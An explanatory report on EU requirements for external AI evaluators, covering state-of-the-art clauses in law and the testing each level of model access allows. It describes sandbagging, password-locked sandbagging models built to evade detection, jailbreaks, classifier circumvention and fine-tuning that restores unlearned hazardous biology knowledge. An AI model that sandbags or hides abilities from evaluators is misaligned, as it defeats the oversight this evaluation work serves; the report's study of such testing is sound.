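# Requirements on third-party AI evaluators: current methods and matching model access

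## External evaluators, their methods and their access

An external evaluator is a person or organization, independent of an AI developer, that tests the developer's model or checks the developer's claims about it. Regulators care most about tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for weaknesses in the safeguards around those capabilities. Under EU law, a provider is the company that develops a model and places it on the market. Since 2025, some rules have required providers to ensure that tests use state-of-the-art methods and that evaluators get enough access to the model to apply them.

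Providers test their own models too, usually with more staff and computing power than any outsider has. The main argument for outside evaluators is that providers have a conflict of interest. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that the same company judges whether a model is too risky to release and profits from releasing it, which can pressure safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. They also report that British and American government testers found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed.

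### Who the evaluators are

Some external evaluators are government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test models before release, and as state bodies they can draw on national-security expertise that private testers lack. Others are non-profits, such as METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, including AI research, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. Commercial firms include Irregular, which tests hacking ability, and Gray Swan, which tries to break safeguards. The field is small, with a specialised workforce that Brundage and colleagues estimate at a few hundred full-time staff, most of them in a handful of organisations.

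The provider usually commissions the evaluation under a confidential contract that sets what the evaluator may test, see and publish. An evaluator who wants to test the provider's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and sometimes the provider also pays the evaluator. Government institutes do not rely on payment from providers, but their early pre-release tests still depended on a provider's consent.

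The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives three reasons why its members bring in outside evaluators: to confirm the company's own results by rerunning tests or reviewing the reasoning behind them, to study the same question with different methods, and to add expertise the company lacks, for instance in virology. Rerunning a test requires a nearly identical model and full notes on the original procedure, whereas using independent methods requires much more hands-on time with the model. The Forum also advises sharing only the minimum information necessary. Under this approach, access depends on the purpose of the test, and in a voluntary arrangement the provider makes the final decision about that purpose.

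An evaluation, in the sense that matters for most of the rules, measures what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. An audit examines an organisation's records, activities, technology and claims against a standard. Auditors may read board minutes, interview staff and check how a company protects its models from theft, none of which shows up in a model's answers. Brundage and colleagues argue for audits because a model can cause harm inside the company that built it, before any customer uses it. They count METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, among the first such audits and place it at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance.

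### How they test

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of work, describes the main methods. The cheapest are automated question sets, where a second model grades the answers against a rubric written by human experts. Agent evaluations give the model a task that takes many steps. In a common format, evaluators hide a piece of text, called a "flag", in a target computer system and score the model on whether it finds it. Expert red-teamers spend hours trying to get harmful help out of a model. Human uplift studies test whether the model makes a practical difference by comparing people who have it with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. These studies are slow and expensive, so evaluators cannot run them for every risk.

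Each of these methods can miss a dangerous capability that the model has (a false negative) or overestimate what the model can do (a false positive). False positives occur, for example, when evaluators tune their prompts on the same tasks that they later use for scoring, so the institute keeps tuning and scoring tasks separate. More time helps reduce both errors, because evaluators can repeat runs and investigate odd results.

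However, one of the two errors is harder to notice than the other. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the skill, or it may have refused, lacked a tool, or underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). The worst behaviour seen in a test is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

Elicitation is the technical work of closing that gap so that a test does not understate what the model can do. It can be as simple as rewording a prompt or allowing ten attempts instead of one. Much of the work goes into the scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop. In the flag-hunting task, a scaffold lets the model run a command, read the error message and try again, whereas a model without one could only describe what it would type. The institute wrote that it had "a long way to go"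 before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could. It also thought the science was too immature for outside tests to certify a system as safe.

### Three depths of access

What an evaluator can elicit from a model depends on the access the provider grants. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts model access into three levels.

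With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, which can show whether the model failed a task or declined it without saying so. Black-box access can also cover special versions of the model. The most useful is the helpful-only model, which lacks the training that makes the public version refuse harmful requests. If a helpful-only model answers a question about a pathogen incorrectly, the evaluator gets evidence about what the model knows, whereas a refusal from the public version would not show whether it knew the answer.

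Grey-box access adds a limited view of a model's internals, or a limited ability to change them. For example, it may let an evaluator read log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next piece of text before choosing one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model gives a harmful one-word answer with a probability of one in a thousand. An evaluator who can only repeat the question has about a one-in-ten chance of seeing that answer in 100 tries. One who can read log-probabilities finds the answer's log-probability, about −6.9, with a single query. The advantage is smaller for long tasks, which a model can complete in many different wordings.

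Grey-box access also includes fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the evaluator picks. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't, so it gives a better estimate of the upper limit of the model's abilities. Some grey-box arrangements include some of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Evaluators can train a small classifier, called a probe, on activations to look for signs of sandbagging.

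White-box access gives an evaluator all the activations, logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) and gradients, and lets them fine-tune the model in any way. Gradients measure how much the output would change if an input or an internal number changed slightly. An evaluator can use them to search for a small internal adjustment that turns a refusal into an answer, and so uncover a capability that no prompt had revealed.

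The labels are not fully settled. Brundage and colleagues, writing in the same month, place written reasoning under grey-box access but put helpful-only models and custom fine-tuning in a separate "outside-the-box" class, along with training data and internal documents. A contract that specifies only "grey-box access" therefore leaves much of the evaluator's access undefined.

At the start of 2026, most external evaluators still had only black-box access, and Charnock and colleagues knew of none who had tried white-box methods on a model with secret weights. Providers have reason to limit access, since log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture and a helpful-only model will help a malicious user with a cyberattack. Many of the deeper tests can run through an interface that keeps the weights on the provider's servers, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

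### Information, time and compute

Evaluators need information as well as access to the model. Charnock and colleagues list four useful kinds: what went into the training data, how the provider will deploy the model, what its own tests found, and which safeguards it has built. Even a small detail can change how an evaluator interprets a result. For example, a model may fail a chemistry question because the provider told it to avoid the subject in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. A company that will not share documents may offer a statement instead. OpenAI, for instance, attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The statement was useful, but METR had to rely on OpenAI's account of those results.

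Time is often the tightest limit on external evaluations. In its first year, the AI Security Institute estimated that a round of automated tests took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. Tests with bespoke elicitation took another week or two, and full expert red-teaming took several weeks. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. By the institute's estimates, that is enough for a quick automated screen but leaves little time to follow up a worrying result.

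Compute, the processing power to run the model many thousands of times, matters for the same reason. Outside evaluators usually have a fraction of the provider's budget. Brundage and colleagues also report that some providers limit the number of queries so tightly that the limits delay testing, and that some update the model partway through, which invalidates the earlier results.

Some of these resources can partly make up for a lack of others. Log-probabilities, for example, save time because they give a firm estimate from fewer runs. Other shortages can't be offset in this way. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour, is very hard to find without access to the model's internals, even with the complete training data. An evaluator who has full white-box access but only three days will also make little progress.

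### An invented example

Suppose a hypothetical model can do 60 out of 100 hazardous tasks, and the provider has set its danger threshold at 50. The public version refuses half of those 60, which leaves 30. The evaluator's scaffold is weak, so the model fails a third of the remaining tasks because it runs out of memory or cannot recover from an error. The measured score is 20, and the model appears to be well below the threshold.

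Two things can improve: the evaluator can get a helpful-only version, which refuses nothing, or build a better scaffold, which loses nothing.

| Version of the model | Weak scaffold | Better scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Public version | 20 | 30 |
| Helpful-only version | 40 | 60 |

The score crosses the threshold only when the evaluator has both the best methods and a helpful-only model. A rule that required the best methods but not access would produce a score of 30, and a rule that guaranteed a helpful-only model to an evaluator with an outdated scaffold would produce 40. In both cases the model would pass, and the result would be a false negative. The two losses multiply, so an evaluator with both problems would get a score of 20 (60 × ½ × ⅔).

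In practice, the losses from refusals and from a weak scaffold are harder to separate, and no evaluator knows in advance that the true figure is 60. A score of 20 could come from a model that can do 20 tasks or one that can do 60, and the evaluator can find out which only by removing the refusals and improving the scaffold. A determined attacker who got past the refusals and built good software around the model would get it to do all 60.

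### From favour to partial duty

At first, outside testing before release happened because providers agreed to it. In July 2025 the EU received the final version of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Код of Practice's Safety and Security chapter ("the Code") applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the legal category for the most capable general models. Providers that sign the chapter commit to letting qualified outsiders evaluate these models with adequate access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), this duty does not apply if the model has already proved comparably safe, or if the provider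 cannot secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

The AI Act's own duties for these providers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its powers include obtaining access to models for evaluation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's note *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027.

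## How a rule can require state-of-the-art methods

A law that requires good testing has to describe what good testing is, but the best methods for testing AI models change within months. Drafters have four main ways to deal with this. The wordings in the table are invented, and all concern the same duty to test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks.

| Type of rule | Invented wording | Who decides what complies | How it fails |
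|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | "The provider runs tests A, B and C." | The lawmaker, on the day it adopts the list | The tests go out of date |
| Named standard | "The provider follows standard X, 2026 edition." | The body that writes the standard | The edition lags behind, or a private body ends up writing the law |
| Moving clause | "The provider uses methods that are at least state of the art." | The provider at first, then the regulator and the courts | Nobody knows in advance exactly what complies |
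| Performance target | "The provider's tests find at least 90% of the attacks the model can carry out." | Whoever measures the result | The result may be impossible to measure |

Fixed lists are the easiest to enforce, because an inspector only has to check that the provider ran tests A, B and C, and the provider knows in advance what the inspector will look for. But legislation records technology at one moment and then stays the same until the next amendment, as Heselhaus (2024) points out in *Der Stand der Technik im Schweizer Umweltrecht und die beste verfügbare Technik*, a legal opinion for the Swiss environment office. Lists can also slow progress, because manufacturers tend to drop alternatives that the law does not reward. If only tests A, B and C counted, a provider would have little reason to pay for a better one. A list that only gives examples avoids this problem, but then someone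 has to check that each alternative works at least as well as the listed tests.

A rule that names a standard leaves the decision to a standards body, usually a private organisation where manufacturers, scientists, users and authorities negotiate a text until they broadly agree. *Wie wirken Standards und Normen im Recht* (Hübner, 2011) explains that German courts treat such standards as recommendations, which may match accepted practice or lag behind it. Courts assume that a company following one has followed accepted practice only until someone proves otherwise (a rebuttable presumption). According to Hübner, the German constitution does not allow lawmakers to keep up by referring to a private standard "as amended", because they would give up control over what the law will require. They can name a particular edition, but it will go out of date just as a fixed list does.

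A moving clause refers to whatever the best methods are at the time, so a new method can count without any amendment. Heselhaus describes this as cutting the law's reaction time to zero. A company also cannot keep using the methods that were good enough when it first got its permit. The drawback is uncertainty, because the company has to work out for itself what the state of the art is, and a regulator who disagrees has to prove that the company fell short.

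A performance target sets a result and leaves the method open, as emission limits do in environmental law. Heselhaus objects that a limit has to be achievable when lawmakers adopt it, so it does not tighten when technology improves. AI testing has the additional problem that nobody can count the abilities a test missed, whereas an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions. Researchers can train a model to hide a known ability and see whether a method finds it, but a method that succeeds may still miss abilities that nobody deliberately hid. A limit on the model's own score would be worse, because a provider could meet it by testing with a poor scaffold.

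### The AI Act and the Code's glossary

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", so the requirement changes as methods improve. Its two conditions can conflict, because a protocol becomes standard only after many people have used it for a while, and by then it may no longer be state of the art. The Act does not define "state of the art", but the Code does for providers that sign it. Providers that don't sign must still meet Article 55, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that a signatory complies.

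The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) ranks methods at three levels. Best practice is what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk at a given time. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". More innovative methods rank above the state of the art.

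The difference between the two lower levels affects who sets the standard. The experts who led the drafting write, in a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. If the Code required only best practice, this small group would set its own standard, and poor testing would comply if all of them tested poorly. A university or an outside evaluator could advance the state of the art without the providers' agreement by publishing a better method. However, the definition does not specify who decides where the forefront is, or how much evidence a new method needs before providers have to use it.

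The Code also uses the word "appropriate". Samwald and colleagues define an appropriate measure as one that is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it is best practice, state of the art or more innovative. Providers must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to evaluate models, to work out how harm could occur, and to estimate its probability and severity, but their safety mitigations, such as refusal training and output filters, only have to be appropriate. On paper, a provider could protect its model with best practice but would have to test that protection with state-of-the-art techniques. One of the recitals, the introductory clauses that guide interpretation, narrows this difference by stating that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art.

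As an exception, that recital also lets a provider use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. A low score on a simple test would rarely be enough, since the model may have refused or sandbagged. The exception fits better where the evidence doesn't depend on a score. For example, a provider doesn't need an advanced test to show that a model without sound output cannot clone a voice. Measure 3.2, the Code's main clause on evaluations, does not repeat the exception, which leaves some doubt about how far a provider can rely on it.

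The Code's full requirements, including the state-of-the-art duty, apply to the assessment before release and to full reassessments afterwards. The quicker checks that providers run during development need not meet them.

### What the Code requires of a test

Measure 3.2 lists example tests, including question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies, but does not require any particular one. It does require some open-ended testing, to find behaviour that nobody thought to look for. The detailed requirements in Appendix 3 describe the qualities of a good evaluation and leave the choice of technique mostly open.

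Appendix 3.1 requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result is accurate in the test setting. Samwald and colleagues list ways to show this, such as using large enough samples, repeating tests under different conditions and keeping test questions out of the training data. Sample size alone can change the conclusion. A model that succeeds at a cyberattack one time in five has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so a tester who stopped after five runs could easily report that the model can't do it. With 20 runs, the chance of missing the ability falls to about 1%.

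External validity means the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Providers can support a claim of external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. For instance, a practice network that nobody defends is easier to attack than a company with a security team. Reproducibility means other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Providers can show it by having the test peer reviewed, by having it independently repeated, or by giving the AI Office the test code and data.

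Reproducibility can conflict with the demand for state-of-the-art methods. A technique that a research team invented last month may find more than any older one, but nobody else has had time to repeat it. The Code requires both and does not specify which takes priority.

Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, requires providers to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that the tester elicits too little of the model's capability, and the risk that the model deceives the tester, for example by sandbagging. The techniques include giving the model more computing power per answer, improving its scaffold and tools, and fine-tuning it. At a minimum, the provider's elicitation must match what the relevant misuse actors could achieve, and the test must match the expected use of the model. For example, if the provider plans to build the model into a coding product with internet access,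 a test without internet access would fall short. The provider must also consider how companies use similar models, if it knows about those uses and cannot rule them out for its own model.

The requirement to match misuse actors works rather like a performance target, since it sets a level to reach and leaves the technique open. The level depends on the risk scenario, which the provider writes. A well-funded criminal group is harder to match than a lone amateur with a chatbot subscription.

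The Code does not specify how capable these misuse actors are, although it does for attackers who try to steal a model. Samwald and colleagues describe outside attackers who don't work for a state as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A similar description of misuse actors would make the minimum level of elicitation easier to check.

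Appendix 3.3 requires providers to test their safety mitigations, again with at least state-of-the-art techniques. The more a provider relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test it. If a model can produce detailed information about dangerous pathogens and only a filter keeps that information from users, the provider has to test the filter very thoroughly. The tests must include deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) and fine-tuning that removes refusals. The provider also has to consider whether anyone has already got past the safeguards and how likely the safeguards are to become less effective.

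### Whose duty it is

All of these duties fall on the provider. Outside evaluators do not sign the Code, and it places no direct duty on them to use good methods. The standard applies to them only through Appendix 3.5 (Samwald et al.), which requires providers to ensure that independent external evaluators conduct evaluations "pursuant to this Appendix 3". If an evaluator uses an outdated scaffold, the provider has broken its commitment, and the AI Office has to raise this with the provider.

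A provider will therefore want a contract that obliges the evaluator to meet Appendix 3. Such a contract could weaken the evaluator's independence, since a provider that can reject a method as outdated could also reject one for producing unwelcome results. The Code requires evaluators to be free from the provider's control when they reach conclusions, but this protects their findings more clearly than their choice of method.

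The requirement also doesn't apply to every outside evaluator. Providers must let some of them test models after release as part of market monitoring, but the monitoring clause doesn't mention Appendix 3. An academic testing a model under that clause can use any method, including one that is years old.

Measure 10.1 also requires providers to keep track of why they chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method if they rely on it to meet the Code. They must give the AI Office these justifications on request, but can wait until then to compile them in one place. A justification that only cites what competitors do would show at most that the method is best practice, which is not enough for model evaluations.

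The Office can compare these reasons with what the testers did. Around the time of release, the provider sends the Office a report describing how testers ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how they elicited the model's abilities. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. A reader with technical skills could see from those samples that the model refused a task or that a scaffold crashed, even if the provider's summary listed only a low score.

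### The three levels in German law

German technology law has ranked methods in a similar way for decades. The leading case concerned a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, in the west of the country. In 1972 the authorities granted a first partial construction permit for it, and the owner of a nearby farm sued. The law allowed a licence only if the operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A regional court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria, and referred the question upwards. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) upheld the wording and described three levels that lawmakers can choose from:

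- **Generally recognised technical rules.** Agencies and courts only have to find out what most practising technicians think. This is fairly easy, but the rules lag behind new technology.
- **State of the art.** A technique can count before practitioners generally recognise it or have confirmed it in practice. The law keeps up better, but agencies and courts find it harder to establish the facts.
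- **State of science and technology.** This was the level in the nuclear law. It refers to current scientific knowledge and requires the greatest effort to keep up.

Heselhaus found the same three levels in the environmental law of the EU, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. He writes that state-of-the-art techniques must be usable in practice at a reasonable cost, while the state of science and technology includes the newest techniques, even if no one has yet tried them in operation.

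The Code's terms do not match these levels. Its "best practice" depends on acceptance among providers, much like the generally recognised rules. Its "state of the art" includes the forefront of research and does not mention cost, so it is closer to the German state of science and technology. A provider whose lawyers read "state of the art" in its German sense could therefore aim too low. A recital elsewhere in the Code does address cost, by treating a more efficient method with equal or better safety results as an advance in the state of the art.

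DVGW, the German gas and water association, notes that different fields of law use different state-of-the-art clauses, which creates legal uncertainty, and cites a count of about forty in the legal literature. Heselhaus shows that even a single law, the EU's regulation on medical devices, uses several versions, from the generally recognised state of the art to the state of science and technology, partly depending on how directly a clause affects patients. He concludes that "state of the art" has a definite meaning only within a particular clause and in light of what that clause protects.

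He also argues that the level should depend on the danger. Generally recognised rules are good enough for calculating whether a building will stand, because long-established methods already make buildings safe. For serious dangers to health, lawmakers may need the highest level, and a company may then have to develop a new technique before it can start work. The Code is less strict, because a provider may go ahead even where the available tests may understate what a model can do, provided it allows for this with a safety margin and the risk is still acceptable.

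### Is a moving clause too vague to enforce?

The main objection to a moving clause is that companies can't know what it requires and regulators can't prove someone has broken it. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted part of this objection in 1978, acknowledging that undefined terms leave agencies and courts to do work that lawmakers have not done. It still thought rigid rules would be worse, because they would hold back technical development and make people less safe. It called the open wording a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights" and was willing to tolerate some legal uncertainty where the alternative was unworkable rules or no rules.

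The Court considered whether such a clause is constitutional, not whether regulators can enforce it well. The AI Office is also in a weaker position than the German authorities were. The Kalkar reactor needed a licence to operate, so an authority had to decide what the clause required before anyone switched the reactor on. An AI provider decides this itself, and the AI Office may not see the full report until the model is on the market.

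The Kalkar case was also about a licence, whereas breaches of the AI Act can lead to fines, and the argument for clear rules is stronger where the state can punish people. German criminal law does punish breaches of one open clause of this kind, which requires builders to follow the accepted rules of their craft. As DVGW points out, Prussian law already included this duty in its chapter on crimes and punishments in 1794. But "accepted rules" is the lowest of the three levels, and a court can establish what those rules are by asking practitioners.

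Expertise is probably the bigger problem. Heselhaus warns that moving clauses shift work from lawmakers to regulators, and that enforcement suffers when regulators lack money and staff. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code raised similar concerns about the AI Office in a statement on the Future of Life Institute website. They praised the Office's technical staff but wrote that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI. They wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

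The AI Office does not need to know exactly where the state of the art is to object to a provider that ran each test once, used no scaffold or can't justify its methods. It would find it much harder to object to a provider that chose one new elicitation technique over another when experts disagree about which works better. A fixed list of tests would settle both cases quickly, but if the tests were out of date, a dangerous model could pass them all.

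EU law on industrial pollution combines a moving clause with a written minimum. Plants have to use the best available techniques, and authorities, industry and other interested groups regularly write down what those techniques are, through a procedure called the Seville process. Part of what they write is binding as a minimum, so regulators only have to work out what has changed since the last edition. The process takes enormous effort, and Heselhaus reports that national administrations still struggle to put the results into law on time. An equivalent for AI testing could start with requirements that go out of date slowly, such as a minimum number of runs or a description of the attacker that elicitation has to match, and leave scaffolds and prompting techniques to the moving clause.

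## What each depth of access lets an evaluator test

Even if a rule requires state-of-the-art elicitation, an evaluator can use only the techniques its access allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists the main testing methods and the access each one needs. It reviews earlier research and does not measure how much deeper access improves a test. Later experiments measured this and found that fine-tuning and training data made a large difference, while tools for reading a model's internals often added little.

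### Black-box access

With black-box access, evaluators can run question sets, put the model in a scaffold and try to get past its refusals by hand. They can also automate this last step with a program that rewrites a prompt many times and keeps the versions that come closest to producing a harmful answer. Or they can find a prompt that works on a public model, whose internals anyone can inspect, and try it on the closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of 2023, were found this way.

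Providers can make these tests more informative by removing safeguards, without revealing the model's internals. A helpful-only version of the model doesn't refuse requests, but a product may also have separate classifiers that block dangerous prompts and answers. An evaluator that tests only the finished product can't tell whether the model or a classifier stopped a request. Suppose 2 of 100 harmful requests succeed with the classifiers on and 40 succeed with them off. The classifiers stop 38 requests that the model would have answered, so anyone who gets past them would succeed 20 times as often. The evaluator would do well to use its remaining time to attack the classifiers.

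Charnock and colleagues also list checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. If an early checkpoint completes a task and the final model fails, the final model may still have the ability, so the evaluator has a reason to keep testing for it. The model's written reasoning may explain the failure, but it isn't always accurate. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models' explanations did not match how they had reached their decisions.

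The main weakness of black-box testing is that evaluators can try only a tiny sample of the possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that there are vastly more possible inputs of just 20 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) than particles in the known universe. A provider that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer those well without fixing the underlying flaw.

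*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because its results show how the system would behave in practice. Deeper methods lack this advantage. For example, an odd pattern in the activations shows only that something may be wrong. The advantage is weaker when evaluators test a helpful-only model or one without classifiers, because customers don't use those versions.

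Plain queries carry the least risk for the provider because they reveal little about how a model works. The main risks come from special versions of the model and from the evaluator's notes on which prompts got past the safeguards.

### Log-probabilities

A black-box evaluator has to run the model many times to estimate how likely an answer is. If the true probability is one in a thousand, an estimate from about 4,000 runs still has a typical error of half that probability.

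With log-probabilities, an evaluator can calculate the probability of a given answer. Suppose the answer has three tokens. The model gives the first a probability of 0.5, the second 0.1 given the first, and the third 0.02 given the first two. The probability of the whole answer is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001. Adding the logarithms gives the same result (−0.69 − 2.30 − 3.91 ≈ −6.9), and computers handle such sums better than products of many tiny numbers. The evaluator needs an interface that can score text the evaluator supplies, as well as text the model produces.

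Access to a model's output probabilities lets an evaluator measure its score on a question set more precisely. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, a single run could easily give a score of 45% or 55% by luck. Averaging the probabilities of the correct answers gives exactly 50% every time. This does not make up for a poor choice of questions. It also works less well when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the probability of the final answer then depends on which reasoning it happened to write.

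Grey-box access also allows tests of what was in the training data, since a model often assigns a surprisingly high probability to text it has already seen. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes this as a privacy test called membership inference. An evaluator could use the same idea to check whether its own test questions leaked into the training data. Log-probabilities can also reveal architectural details that competitors would like to know, including the size of the model's internal layers.

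### Fine-tuning as a stress test

Che and colleagues compare fine-tuning and other ways of tampering with a model to stress tests in safety engineering, where a building must withstand several times its normal load. They tested the idea on unlearning, training intended to erase dangerous knowledge.

The researchers used eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They saved copies at several stages and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each one with five methods that search for prompts and six that tamper with the model's weights or activations. The table gives some of the scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score about 25%.

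| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who could only write prompts would have measured a score of 28% for the model trained with representation rerouting, barely better than guessing, and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering raised the score to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. Only tamper attack resistance withstood tampering well, but models trained with it often produced disfluent text, which would make them of little use.

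The knowledge came back after very little training. No fine-tuning attack used more than 128 examples or 16 training steps, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. That much training is probably too little to teach a model much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model.

For an open or stolen model, a fine-tuning test measures the risk directly, because attackers can fine-tune the model too. For a closed model, the test is useful only if it predicts what attackers can do with prompts. Che and colleagues found that the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models. It also matched or beat a UK AI Security Institute prompt attack, kept secret from most of the team, on 60 of the 65. A score after fine-tuning is therefore a reasonably cautious estimate of what an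 undiscovered prompt might achieve, although it was too low for five models when compared with the secret attack.

The estimate can also be much too high. For representation rerouting, tampering gave 66% and the best prompt attack gave 28%, so a provider could fairly object that customers of a closed model may never get near the higher figure. All 65 models came from the same small original, so the pattern may not hold for larger ones. Nine models trained to refuse harmful requests showed a similar pattern, but nine were too few to show whether tampering results reliably predict how well prompt attacks work.

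Fine-tuning leaves the evaluator with sensitive material: a version of the model without refusals, the examples that produced it, and notes on what worked. The provider can still keep the weights. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an online interface.

### Reading and changing activations

White-box access lets an evaluator study all the activations, often with a probe. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes deception probes, trained on true and false statements by a model, and sandbagging probes, trained on tests in which the model had instructions to underperform. An evaluator could build and use a sandbagging probe like this:

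1. Run the model on a set of questions, telling it to do its best in half of the runs and to underperform in the other half.
2. Record the activations at one layer of the network. Each run gives a long list of numbers and a label, "honest" or "sandbagging".
3. Train a classifier that gives each activation a weight, so that the weighted sum is high for sandbagging runs and low for honest ones. Check it on runs that were not part of its training.
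4. Run the model on the real test, without either instruction, and calculate the same sum.

Suppose a layer had only two activations and the classifier learned weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. Activations of 3 and 1 would give (2 × 3) − 1 − 1 = 4, which a standard formula converts to a 98% probability of sandbagging. Activations of 0.5 and 2 would give −2, which converts to 12%.

These percentages only measure how closely the activations resemble the training examples. A model told to underperform may have different activations from one that underperforms without being told to, and the probe may be detecting something else that the sandbagging runs had in common. The evaluator also needs scores from harmless runs to know which scores are normal.

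A probe that finds nothing can also be informative. Casper and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who suspects that a model adjusts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Queries can only reveal instances of this. If a classifier can't distinguish the two kinds of user from the model's activations, that is stronger evidence that the model won't treat them differently, though a better classifier might still distinguish them.

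Steering changes a model's activations instead of only reading them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a model on pairs of honest and dishonest responses and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a list of numbers that roughly represents honesty. Adding this list to the activations while the model answers should push it towards honesty, and the evaluator can compare the steered answer with the normal one. An evaluator whose contract only allows viewing activations could not do this.

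Gradients make the search for weaknesses more efficient. Words can't be changed by small amounts the way activations can, so evaluators searching for prompts use gradients only to choose which replacements to try. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as slow versions of the same search, because they need many queries to estimate what a gradient shows at once. Gradient searches often find gibberish prompts that a person would never think to try, while human testers find prompts in ordinary language that expose weaknesses, so a thorough evaluation uses both methods.

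Gradients can also show which parts of an input most influenced a decision, and Tlaie and Farrell list unusual gradient patterns as a possible sign of a backdoor. Full access also lets evaluators write their own loss function, the formula that training minimises. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate examples, but a custom loss function could, for instance, train it to complete a dangerous task while keeping its other behaviour the same.

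Providers face the most risk at this depth of access. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients can help an outsider reconstruct parts of a model, possibly even its weights. Casper and colleagues write that a small subset of the weights is probably safe to share, but that certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone calculate the rest. They propose a procedure in which providers can object to specific requests and someone else settles disputes. They also argue that evaluators may be a smaller risk than a provider's own staff, since AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

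### Catching a model that underperforms on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) compared black-box tests, probes and fine-tuning in one exercise. A red team trained five models, two of which sandbagged on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the red team prove that these two models had the hidden ability. The other three were harmless decoys. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had trained them.

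In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It wrongly flagged all three decoys and missed one of the two sandbagging models. The red team had trained the sandbagging models to copy the answers of a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. A deception probe correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models across many tests, but it was also set off by odd habits the red team had given the decoys, such as using double negatives.

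In the second phase, the blue team could also fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct answers from the tests. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The blue team still classified only two of the five correctly, because some decoys also improved after fine-tuning.

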